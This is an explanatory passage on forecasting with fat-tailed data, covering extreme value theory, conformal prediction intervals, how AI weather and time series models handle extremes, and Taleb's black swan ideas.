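Lowering the threshold gives more excesses, but the theory holds only far enough into the tail. Under a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, doubling the distance from the mean should eventually divide the probability of exceeding it by 8. Going from 1 to 2 standard deviations divides that probability by only 4.5, and going from 4 to 8 divides it by 7.6. The scale parameter β absorbs some of this difference, but a threshold that is too low still biases the estimate. Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range in which the estimated ξ stays fairly constant.

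Taleb argued in 2008 that extreme value theory works better on computers than in the real world, because its results depend on a tail index that nobody can measure well. Across more than 40,000 estimates from samples of economic data, the average error in the index was above 1. Suppose losses follow a power law starting at 1, and an insurer pays in full any loss above 20. If the index is 2 instead of 3, such losses are 20 times as likely and a third larger on average, so the insurer's expected cost is about 27 times as high.

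By 2020 Taleb had become much more favorable to methods for measuring the tail. He and his colleagues call them "quite potent" and argue that tail indices can be estimated fairly quickly. This can be reconciled with the earlier position. A few hundred extreme observations can usefully show that a tail is a power law with an index near 3, but the remaining error in the index makes the loss from a very remote event highly uncertain.

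### McNeil and Frey's combination with GARCH

The bank's estimate of 11.7% applies to an average day over the long run and does not adjust for whether the market is calm or in a crisis. The fifty excesses may also have come from only two or three crises, which would make them less informative than fifty independent losses.

Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey (2000) therefore combined extreme value theory with GARCH. They first fit a GARCH model and calculate its standardized residuals, which are closer to independent than the raw errors and have a roughly constant spread. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest of these residuals and multiply its quantile by the standard deviation that GARCH forecasts for the next day:

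limit for tomorrow's loss = −forecast return + forecast standard deviation × quantile of the standardized losses

Suppose 10% of standardized losses exceed 1.15, and the fitted parameters are ξ = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The 99% quantile is then 1.15 + 2.5 × (10^0.2 − 1) = 2.61, compared with 2.33 under a normal distribution. If the forecast return is zero, a standard deviation of 1% gives a limit of 2.6%. In the earlier GARCH example, the forecast variance rose to 2.50 after a sudden error of −4. The standard deviation was then 1.58, so the next day's limit would be 4.1%.

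McNeil and Frey tested the method on daily returns for stocks, an exchange rate and gold. At high quantiles, its breach rates were generally closer to the expected rates than those of GARCH with normal shocks. The method also has an advantage over GARCH with Student-t shocks because it estimates each tail separately and the middle of the distribution does not influence the result. But it cannot widen the limit before the first large loss of a crisis, and its estimate of a one-in-10,000 shock is still an extrapolation.

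### Can forecasters predict the mean of a fat-tailed variable?

A forecast of an average relies on the law of large numbers, by which the average of a growing sample approaches the true mean. If the tail index is 1 or less, the true mean is infinite and the sample average never converges. Taleb and colleagues conclude that such variables are "simply not forecastable". If the index is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite, but the sample average approaches it very slowly.

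As in the earlier discussion of averages, the error then shrinks like n^(1/α − 1), so halving it takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data.

| Tail index | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| above 2 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times |
| 1.13 | about 410 times |
| 1 or less | no amount is enough |

Taleb and colleagues say that, for a Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.13, one needs 10¹⁴ observations to match the reliability gained from 30 normal ones. This index corresponds roughly to the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases make up four-fifths of the total. The number of observations needed depends on how one measures reliability. By the formula above, matching the √30-fold reduction in error takes about 3 million observations, which is far fewer but still more than anyone could collect for pandemics or wars.

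They also suggest treating variables with an index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. This is a rule of thumb, since above 2 the error eventually shrinks at the normal rate. Daily stock returns, with an index of about 3, are above this cutoff. Squared returns are below it, with an index of about 1.5, yet forecasters predict volatility with some success because a GARCH model accounts for part of the fat tail. The rule is therefore too pessimistic when applied to the pooled data if a good conditional model exists.

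It also concerns means, whereas a forecast interval needs only quantiles, which exist for every tail index. Taleb and colleagues accept that the probability of exceeding a threshold can be easy to estimate even when the mean is not. But they argue that these probabilities are of little use for managing risk, because the loss depends on how far the outcome exceeds the threshold. They criticize forecasting tournaments on the same grounds.

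### Pandemic deaths

In a 2020 *Nature Physics* paper, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb applied extreme value theory to 72 historical epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. They estimated a tail index below 1, which implies that the expected number of deaths is infinite.

Exponential growth is one way such a tail can arise. If an outbreak grows to e^r deaths and r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, then

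P(deaths > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

The growth exponent r has a thin tail, but the death toll has a power-law tail with index λ. Small errors in r also cause very large errors in the death toll.

An obvious objection is that a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the expected number of deaths must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb accept this and call the mean only "apparently" infinite. Their method stretches the range between zero and the world population, H, into one without an upper limit. Leaving out a small adjustment for the minimum size, the new variable is

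z = −H × ln(1 − deaths/H)

When 1% of the population dies, the transformed value z differs from the number of deaths by only about 0.5%, so the transformation barely changes the historical data. Fitting the tail to z and converting the result back gives a finite mean.

Capping deaths at the world's population makes the mean finite, but it can still be almost impossible to estimate. If deaths per pandemic follow a power law from 1,000 to 8 billion with an index of 0.5, the mean is 2.8 million, and 65% of it comes from pandemics that kill more than a billion people. About one pandemic in 1,500 would be that large, and none has ever occurred. With an index of 0.8, the mean is only 92,000.

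The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues raised a different objection, selection bias. They argued that tens of millions of small outbreaks must have occurred, and that analyzing only the largest is misleading. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory is designed for studying the largest events, and that small outbreaks are irrelevant to the tail of pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths. They also drew nine random sets of 30 events from the 72, and the estimated index stayed fairly stable across the sets.

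The reply is right about small outbreaks. But random subsets cannot correct for death tolls that historians have systematically exaggerated, or show that medieval plagues are a good guide to modern ones. The sample is also small. If the index were 0.67 and all 72 events lay in the tail, the standard error formula would give a 95% range from about 0.5 to 1.1. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, which reanalyzes the same data, concludes that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, could explain them equally well. The data show that pandemic deaths are extremely uneven, but they are weaker evidence for an infinite or nearly infinite mean.

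### AI weather models and storms they have never seen

Weather forecasters have far more data than historians of epidemics, and they can directly test how well their models extrapolate. Traditional weather models solve physical equations that also apply to unprecedented conditions. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they might fail when an event is stronger than any in their training data.

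Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. To make strong cyclones gray swans for the model, they removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the 1979 to 2015 training data. As a control, they trained other versions on an equally small dataset that kept the strong storms. They used the models to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

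A lower central pressure means a stronger storm. The cut removed every training sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, and the Category 5 storms fell below 970. The control versions forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The versions trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. They were as accurate as the control versions on ordinary weather, so average scores would not have revealed this failure.

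The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. It could then forecast some Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently by using what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure but form differently, did not help.

This distinction between a local and a global record also explains a successful forecast for Dubai. In April 2024, the area around the city had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the area's maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data included similar storms in other regions with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the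 models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A much larger test seemed to confirm the weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. The data for 2020 included 162,751 local heat records, counted by place and time. HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at almost all horizons. The AI models underpredicted heat records, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a sign that the models' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

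A perfect forecast of the mean would show the same pattern. Suppose temperature is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both normal, and the predictable part accounts for 90% of the variance. On days that are 4 degrees above average, the predictable part averages 3.6 degrees, so the best forecast is on average 0.4 degrees too low. On days 10 degrees above average, it is 1 degree too low. The error grows in proportion to the extreme even though the forecaster knows the true distribution. Developers trained these AI models to minimize average errors, which pushes their forecasts toward the middle of the possible outcomes, while HRES gives one physically possible outcome.

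Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma, and HRES also did better in their checks that counted false alarms. But later work makes that ranking less secure. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that HRES tended to do better when they scored only the observed extremes, while AI models generally did better on scores that emphasized extremes but also included the other days. The AI models mostly missed records, and HRES mostly raised false alarms.

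Probabilistic AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together represent the uncertainty. This avoids comparing a mean with a single possible outcome. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble on record heat.

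| Forecast | Heat records above every member of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |

The ranges cover different forecast horizons. Because the table includes only observed records, the Brier score is fairer evidence. A simple statistical correction also removes the gap in the table, which suggests that the physics-based ensemble was too narrow or too cool rather than unable to forecast records. WeatherNext 2 still beat the corrected ensemble on the Brier score.

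Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, measured how far each new extreme exceeded the old record, in standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. For heat forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles improved a tail-weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Results for wind were mixed.

The larger figures rest on only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement that far into the tail came from days without such a record, because the physics-based ensemble gave these extremes about eight times too much probability. The improvement is useful, but it mostly reflects fewer false alarms rather than better prediction of the records that occurred. The results also depend on which estimate of past weather the researchers treat as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues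 used the dataset on which developers had trained most of the AI models. With another dataset, three of the four were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record, although most improved further beyond it.

These successes are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. A local heat record may resemble hotter weather from other places in the model's training data, while the FourCastNet versions trained without strong cyclones had no comparable storm from anywhere in theirs. The objection about mean forecasts also applies less to that experiment, because the control versions had the same design and did reach Category 5 pressures.

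Newer cyclone forecasts are better, but their developers did not withhold the strongest storms from training. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the AI model FGN located about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but tended to underestimate peak winds. WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained partly on a database of historical cyclones, does better on intensity. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of track, intensity and size are on average as accurate as those that leading operational models make at least a day later.

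*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives some evidence of extrapolation. StormGen, a generative model trained without the most extreme rainstorms, still produced storms beyond the range of its training data, toward the longest and most intense of those withheld. But a forecast interval needs the right probability for such storms, which is harder to get than the storms themselves.

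AI models also make much larger ensembles practical. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of appearing in an ensemble of 50 independent forecasts, but a 63% chance of appearing in an ensemble of 1,000, the largest size that WeatherNext Cyclones offers. The larger ensemble reduces the sampling error in the tail, but if the model underestimates the event's probability, adding more members will not correct the error.

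## Can intervals be built without choosing a distribution?

Forecasters can build intervals without choosing a distribution by taking the limits from past residuals instead of from a normal or Student-t curve. The highest coverage level they can reach depends on how many residuals they have. Twelve residuals are enough for an 80% interval but not for a 95% one, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999.

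### Three methods for the same twelve residuals

The wholesaler's errors in the year of the dock strike, from lowest to highest, are −12, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, +1, +1, +2, +2 and +3.

The simplest method uses the quantiles of this list, called empirical quantiles. The 10% quantile is −3, the second-lowest error, and the 90% quantile is +2, the second-highest, so with a forecast of 102 the 80% interval runs from 99 to 104. This interval is too narrow on average. Twelve errors divide the number line into 13 gaps, and if the errors have no ties and their order carries no information, the next error is equally likely to fall in any gap. Nine of the gaps lie between −3 and +2, so the interval's expected coverage is 9/13, or 69%.

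The bootstrap draws residuals at random from the list, with replacement, to simulate many possible futures. For a single month and a fixed forecast, this gives the same limits as the empirical quantiles. It is more useful for quantities with too few examples in the record, such as the total error over three months. The wholesaler draws three residuals, adds them up and repeats this many times. The 80% interval for the total error is −13 to +4. The lower limit is far out because there is a 23% chance of drawing the residual from the strike at least once in three draws.

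Split conformal prediction changes the rank of the residual that sets the limit, so that the coverage is right on average. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and set the rest aside for calibration.
2. Give each of the n calibration observations a score, such as the absolute value of its residual.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the nominal coverage and round up to get a rank k.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the margin on each side of the forecast.

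The wholesaler made each forecast before the month it covers, so all twelve errors can be used for calibration. An 80% interval uses the 11th smallest absolute error, because (12 + 1) × 0.8 = 10.4, which rounds up to 11. That error is 3, so the interval around the forecast of 102 runs from 99 to 105.

The guarantee follows from the same counting argument. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is

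coverage = k/(n + 1)

or slightly more if there are ties. Here it is 11/13, or 85%. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, however fat the tails. Errors with volatility clustering do not, because their order carries information.

### Bootstrapping a series with outliers

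A full bootstrap also accounts for uncertainty in the model's parameters. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (Beyaztas and Shang, 2020) describes a standard version. The forecaster fits a model, builds an artificial series from randomly drawn residuals and refits the model to that series. The new coefficients and another random residual give one simulated future value. After many repetitions, the quantiles of the simulated values become the interval's limits.

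Outliers distort the coefficients in this procedure and leave large residuals in the pool from which the forecaster draws. Robust estimation corrects only the coefficients, so Beyaztas and Shang also shrink the residuals that fit a normal distribution poorly.

They tested the method on simulated series of 100 observations, in which each value was half the previous one plus normally distributed noise. They used 1,999 bootstrap samples per series and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. In one set of simulations, they replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the observations with the value 5, which is more than four standard deviations from the mean. Ordinary and robustly estimated bootstrap intervals generally covered at least 98% of future values instead of the intended 95%. The new method's intervals were much narrower and covered close to 95%.

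These future values contained no outliers. When Beyaztas and Shang added similar outliers to them, every method's intervals covered too few values, and coverage fell further as they added more. Their own method's intervals also covered too few values at short horizons when the past outliers were shocks that carried over into later values. The method is therefore a good choice if the outliers are recording errors, but a wholesaler who expects more strikes should leave October's residual as it is.

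They also forecast twelve months of changes in the exchange rate between the Brazilian real and the US dollar. Every method's 95% intervals contained all twelve outcomes, and the new method's intervals were the narrowest. But intervals with a true coverage of 85% would contain all twelve outcomes 14% of the time if the outcomes were independent, so this test is only weak evidence that the narrower intervals were wide enough.

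Drawing residuals one at a time also breaks up any clusters. In *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates*, Karmakar, Chudý and Wu (2021) instead draw blocks of consecutive residuals, with random starting points and lengths, and join them into a new series. They use this series to forecast averages over long horizons, because empirical quantiles fail when the horizon is long compared with the record. They found that the blocks improved coverage in simulations, but they only conjecture that the method gives the right quantiles in large samples. The new series also can't contain an error larger than the largest in the record.

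### Why a 99.9% interval needs 999 residuals

The rank k cannot exceed n, because there is no (n + 1)-th calibration score. If the formula calls for one, the conformal interval is infinite. For a miss rate q, a finite interval therefore requires

n ≥ (1 − q)/q

| Nominal coverage | Residuals needed | With monthly data | With daily data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 9 months | 2 weeks |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6 years | 1 month |
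| 99% | 99 | 8 years | 5 months |
| 99.9% | 999 | 83 years | 4 years |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 833 years | 40 years |

With the minimum number of residuals, the margin equals the largest absolute error in the record. The wholesaler's 90% interval is ±12 because of one strike, and without the strike it would be ±3.

Fat tails make these outer limits vary widely from one calibration sample to another. The next table shows 99% conformal intervals for errors with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the range that contains the middle 80% of results from different calibration samples.

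| Residuals | Errors | Correct reach on each side | Typical range of the conformal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Normal | 2.58 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| 99 | Student-t, ν = 3 | 3.37 | 2.5 to 7.3 |
| 999 | Normal | 2.58 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| 999 | Student-t, ν = 3 | 3.37 | 3.0 to 4.0 |

The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, but a forecaster has only one. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, note that coverage varies from sample to sample according to a beta distribution, whatever the distribution of the errors. With 99 residuals, a nominal 99% interval has a 14% chance of true coverage below 98%.

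### Combining conformal prediction with extreme value theory

Pasche and colleagues get finite intervals at higher levels by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest calibration scores. This again assumes a distribution, but only for the tail. Because the fitted quantile is often too low, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a 99.9% forecast interval, they can take the upper limit of a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile. If the confidence interval is valid, the forecast interval misses the outcome with probability at most 0.1%, the sum of the two 0.05% error probabilities.

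The simulations used Student-t errors with tail indices between about 3 and 10, 1,000 to 10,000 calibration observations, and nominal levels from 99.9% to 99.999%. The fitted quantile alone gave less than the nominal coverage with small samples and at the highest levels. The version with the most cautious confidence interval reached its target in almost every case but was often wider than necessary. With 1,000 observations and a 99.999% level, the software had numerical difficulties in 85% of the runs.

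Pasche and colleagues then forecast the next day's flow of the Aare river in Bern. They calibrated the intervals on ten years of data, giving more weight to days from the same season as the forecast, and tested them on the next 38 years. At the 99.99% level, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the new ones were finite and met the coverage target. But a correct interval at this level should miss only about 1.4 times in 38 years, so the test can't distinguish it from one that is much too wide. They also left out the years after 1999 because the river's behavior had changed too much. No method that relies on past scores could have guaranteed its coverage through that change.

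### When volatility shifts

In the earlier example with calm periods and crises, a 95% interval calibrated only on calm periods would cover 49% of crisis outcomes. More calibration data from calm periods would not help.

Giving recent residuals more weight helps the interval adapt, but it reduces the effective number of residuals. If yesterday's residual has a weight of 0.95 and each earlier day's weight is 0.95 times the next day's, the weights add up to at most 19. Ordinary conformal prediction needs 19 residuals for a 95% interval, and here the total weight takes the place of that count, so no finite interval above 95% is possible. A factor of 0.99 allows 99% intervals, but a residual then takes 69 days to lose half its weight.

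Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the interval's level instead. The forecaster starts from the target miss rate and updates the level after every outcome:

next level = current level + step × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers the level, so the next interval uses a higher quantile of the scores and is wider. A hit narrows the next interval slightly. The table shows a 90% interval over four days with three misses. The calibration errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster does not update them.

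| Day | Level, step 0.005 | Reach | Level, step 0.05 | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 1.64 | 10.0% | 1.64 | miss |
| 2 | 9.55% | 1.67 | 5.5% | 1.92 | miss |
| 3 | 9.10% | 1.69 | 1.0% | 2.58 | hit |
| 4 | 9.15% | 1.69 | 1.5% | 2.43 | miss |
| 5 | 8.70% | 1.71 | −3.0% | infinite | |

Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005. At that size, three misses widen the interval by only 4%, whereas a step of 0.05 would make the interval infinite after the same three misses.

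They prove that the average miss rate approaches the target over time, whatever process generates the data. For a 90% interval with a step of 0.005, the average miss rate after T forecasts differs from the 10% target by at most 0.905/(0.005 × T), or 181/T. After a year of 250 trading days, this bound is 72 percentage points. It falls to one point after 18,100 forecasts, or about 72 years. The average is usually much closer to the target than this.

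Intervals can achieve exactly their target coverage on average and still have poor coverage in a crisis. For example, infinite intervals on nine days and an empty one on the tenth give an average coverage of 90%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it applies only on average over the stream of data.

Under the update rule, lowering the level from 10% to zero with a step of 0.005 takes 0.10/0.005 = 20 more misses than planned. If the standard deviation triples and the calibration errors stay the same, this takes about 50 trading days, and the interval misses on about half of them. Over a long record, wide intervals in later periods offset these misses in the average coverage, but they don't help someone who relied on the interval during the crisis.

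The forecaster can update the scores as well as the level. Gibbs and Candès predicted squared daily stock returns with a GARCH model that they refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. They divided each error by the forecast variance to get a score, then calculated the quantiles of the scores. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, the 90% intervals performed very badly with a fixed level, but with the adaptive level their coverage stayed within the range expected if misses were independent. Gibbs and Candès show results for four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed level failed on them, but report that the adaptive version did well on all twelve.

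They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, or two years. Twenty extra misses in one month would lower a window's coverage by only four percentage points, so the test could not show how well the intervals did at the start of a crisis. Coverage also varied much more when they did not divide the errors by the forecast variance, so the volatility model still matters, even though the long-run guarantee holds without it.

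### A separate guarantee for each tail

When errors are skewed, conformal intervals with equal margins also miss mostly on one side. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) calculates the lower and upper limits separately, each with its own miss rate. If both limits miss at most 5% of the time, the whole interval misses at most 10%.

They tested this on simulated series of 3,000 observations, repeated 500 times, with a target of 95% for each tail. One set of errors was independent and followed a skewed Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a longer lower tail.

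| Method | Coverage of the lower limit | Coverage of the upper limit | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 93.7% | 100.0% | 3.02 |
| Standard conformal | 90.5% | 100.0% | 2.29 |
| Tail-specific conformal | 95.2% | 95.9% | 2.63 |

Values fell below the standard conformal interval almost twice as often as intended. The tail-specific interval corrected this but was 15% wider. When each value also depended strongly on the previous one, Cuonzo and Deliu used adaptive conformal inference, and the coverage of the lower limit rose from 90.1% to 95.1%. For symmetric Student-t errors, the standard and tail-specific intervals both covered each tail correctly and had almost the same width.

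The tail-specific intervals were also tested on the returns of three exchange-traded funds, starting with forecasts from a GARCH model with Student-t shocks. One fund tracked the S&P 500, with data from 2018 to 2025. The other two tracked US energy stocks and a leveraged version of the Nasdaq-100, with data from 2019 to 2021. The GARCH model's intervals and the standard conformal intervals both missed too often in the lower tail, and the tail-specific intervals came closest to the target miss rate of 10%. That target is far from the 1% that banks use for value at risk.

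Guaranteeing the miss rate on each side separately also takes more data. A 99% interval with a miss rate of 0.5% on each side requires 199 residuals, compared with 99 for a symmetric one. For the wholesaler, an 80% interval with a miss rate of 10% on each side already has to include the strike, and it runs from 90 to 105.

### Student-t, mixture or quantile outputs in machine-learned models

Developers of time series foundation models must choose the form of the forecast distribution. Lag-Llama outputs the parameters of a Student-t distribution, and Toto 1.0 outputs a mixture of Student-t distributions. The first Moirai models use a mixture of normal, Student-t and other distributions. Many newer models, including Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM, output a fixed set of quantiles, which requires no choice of distribution family.

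Adler and colleagues made the fairest comparison by attaching different outputs to the same five models and training them all on the same data. Student-t, mixture and quantile outputs were about equally well calibrated on six datasets. Normal outputs were clearly worse, and their intervals were too wide, as one would expect at these coverage levels if the errors had fat tails.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* compares 14 complete models on 55 dataset configurations. The error in the table is the average gap between the share of outcomes that fell below a forecast quantile and the share that should have, measured separately at each horizon.

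| Output | Models | Calibration error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of distributions | five Moirai models | 7.8 to 8.6 |
| Quantiles | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 | 8.0 to 10.1 |
| Probabilities for ranges of values | TabPFN-TS, Chronos-T5 | 8.7 to 12.5 |
| Simulated paths | Sundial | 16.8 |

Sundial's nominal 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes. The small difference between mixtures and quantiles is not good evidence that either is better, because the models compared also differ in design and training data.

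At long horizons, the way a model extends its forecast seems to matter more than the form of its output. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* reports that TimesFM and Moirai (2026) were almost perfectly calibrated 10 steps ahead on network traffic but severely overconfident at 1,800 steps. TiRex and Chronos-2 were the most robust, even though they output quantiles just as TimesFM does. A likely reason, according to Adler and colleagues, is that some models forecast a short stretch, add their own median or mean forecast to the data as if it had been observed, and continue from there, which discards the uncertainty accumulated so far. Following many randomly drawn paths instead gave better calibration but requires much more computation.

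None of this shows which output is best for rare events. The main results of both calibration studies use only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, so the widest interval they test is 80%. A Student-t output can give a 99.9% interval, but its width depends on the assumed shape of the tail. A model that outputs quantiles usually gives only the levels it was trained on, so a forecaster who needs a more extreme quantile has to extrapolate.

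Forecasters can also correct a trained model with a method closely related to conformal prediction. They check how often past outcomes fell below each forecast quantile and relabel the quantiles to match. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, relabelling raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals on daily Seattle traffic data from 77% to 91%. It works less well when errors depend on the conditions. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of actual speeds were above its 90% quantile instead of the expected 10%. Relabelling left this pattern almost unchanged because it makes the same correction whether the model predicts congestion or free-flowing traffic.

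## Is a black swan the same thing as an event in a fat tail?

No, a fat tail is a property of a probability distribution, while a black swan is an event that a particular observer did not expect. Someone who has fitted a fat tail can see a crash in that tail without being surprised, and a black swan can follow years of data with no sign of fat tails. People often confuse the two, partly because Taleb writes about both.

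### Taleb's three conditions

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three properties. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and afterwards people invent explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the events of 1914, the end of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the internet and the stock market crash of 1987. The failure of something to happen when almost everyone expected it can also be a black swan.

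None of the conditions involves a distribution, and two of them concern what people think before and after the event. Taleb therefore rejects the idea of an "objective Black Swan" that is the same for all observers. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the attackers. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* makes the same point with a turkey, whose slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Taleb insists there that the black swan problem is "not about fat tails", which only make black swans more damaging.

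Some of Taleb's examples fit the definition poorly. The 1987 crash had an obvious precedent in 1929. Taleb (2008) says in *The Fourth Quadrant* that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude, which would make the magnitude a black swan but not the war itself.

### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb uses the name Mediocristan for the thin-tailed world, where no single case has much effect on the total of a large sample, and Extremistan for the fat-tailed world, where one case can make up most of the total.

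Body weight belongs to Mediocristan. If a person weighing 600 kg joins 1,000 people who average 70 kg, the total rises by less than 1%. Wealth belongs to Extremistan. If someone with $50 billion joins 1,000 people who average $100,000, the total becomes about 500 times as large. (Taleb's essay says that adding Bill Gates would multiply it by more than 100,000, but that would require the others to have only about $500 each.)

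Taleb draws the border at the subexponential class described earlier, so an extreme total comes about differently in each. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 meters, they are probably both about 2.05 meters tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it. The same comparison works for forecast errors:

| Chance, in one direction | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 |
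|---|---|---|
| Two errors in a row beyond 3 sigma | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One error beyond 6 sigma | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Two 3-sigma errors are about 1,800 times as likely as one 6-sigma error under the normal distribution, but under the Student-t distribution the 6-sigma error is about 20 times as likely as the two 3-sigma errors.

These two worlds describe how a variable behaves, so they do not depend on an observer as a black swan does. Taleb blurs this distinction a little by also putting any variable whose distribution he does not know into Extremistan, which he says he does for the sake of making decisions. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that "Extremistan" covers both known fat tails and unknown distributions.

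### Grey swans

Taleb uses "grey swan" for a rare event with large consequences that is still consistent with a statistical model. GARP, an association of risk professionals, quotes him describing such events as "modelable". Forecasters can estimate roughly how often they occur but usually cannot say when the next one will come.

Whether an extreme event is a grey or a black swan depends on the observer's model. A daily move beyond 10 sigma is a black swan for someone who uses a normal distribution, but someone who uses a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 should expect a few such moves in a career.

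Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer's data. In the cyclone experiment described earlier, the versions of FourCastNet trained without strong storms failed to forecast the same Category 5 cyclones that the control versions forecast fairly well.

### Four combinations of tails and surprise

| Event | What the observer's model allowed for | Was it a surprise? | Taleb's term |
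|---|---|---|---|
| Sales 2,000 crates below forecast | small errors | no | none |
| A crash like that of 1987, for someone with a fitted power law | rare, very large moves | only in its timing | grey swan |
| The end of a currency peg, for someone using recent price data | small moves | yes | black swan |
| The attacks of September 11, for the victims | nothing of the kind | yes | black swan |

The wholesaler's residuals of −2 in February and July are ordinary events, neither extreme nor surprising. Most forecast errors are like this, whether the series has fat or thin tails.

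**A crash under a fitted power law.** *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) shows the 28,415 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000. The tail follows a power law with an index of about 3, and no single day stands out from it, although the record includes the October 1987 crash. Under a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, a record of that length has about a one-in-three chance of containing a fall of 25 sigma, so a crash of that size is unusual but consistent with the model. However, the fit uses data from after the crash, so it doesn't show what a careful forecaster would have expected in 1986.

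A black swan can come from a calm process whose rules change. Taleb's turkey is fed every day for 1,000 days, and its confidence in the farmer is highest on the day before the slaughter. Those 1,000 days would be weak evidence of safety even if the risk were the same every day, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a daily risk of slaughter as high as 0.3%, or about two-thirds over a year. But the turkey can make this calculation only if it has thought of slaughter, and the risk is not constant, because the farmer has a date in mind.

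The Swiss franc is a real example. In the seven trading days before the central bank ended its limit on the franc in January 2015, the exchange rate with the euro moved by 0.02% or less each day. Then the euro fell by more than 15% against the franc in one day. In *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, Danielsson (2015) calculated how often such a move would occur under standard models. A GARCH model with Student-t shocks gave a frequency of once in 2.1 million years (the paper's data page gives 13.9 million). With normal shocks, the probability was too small for the software to calculate.

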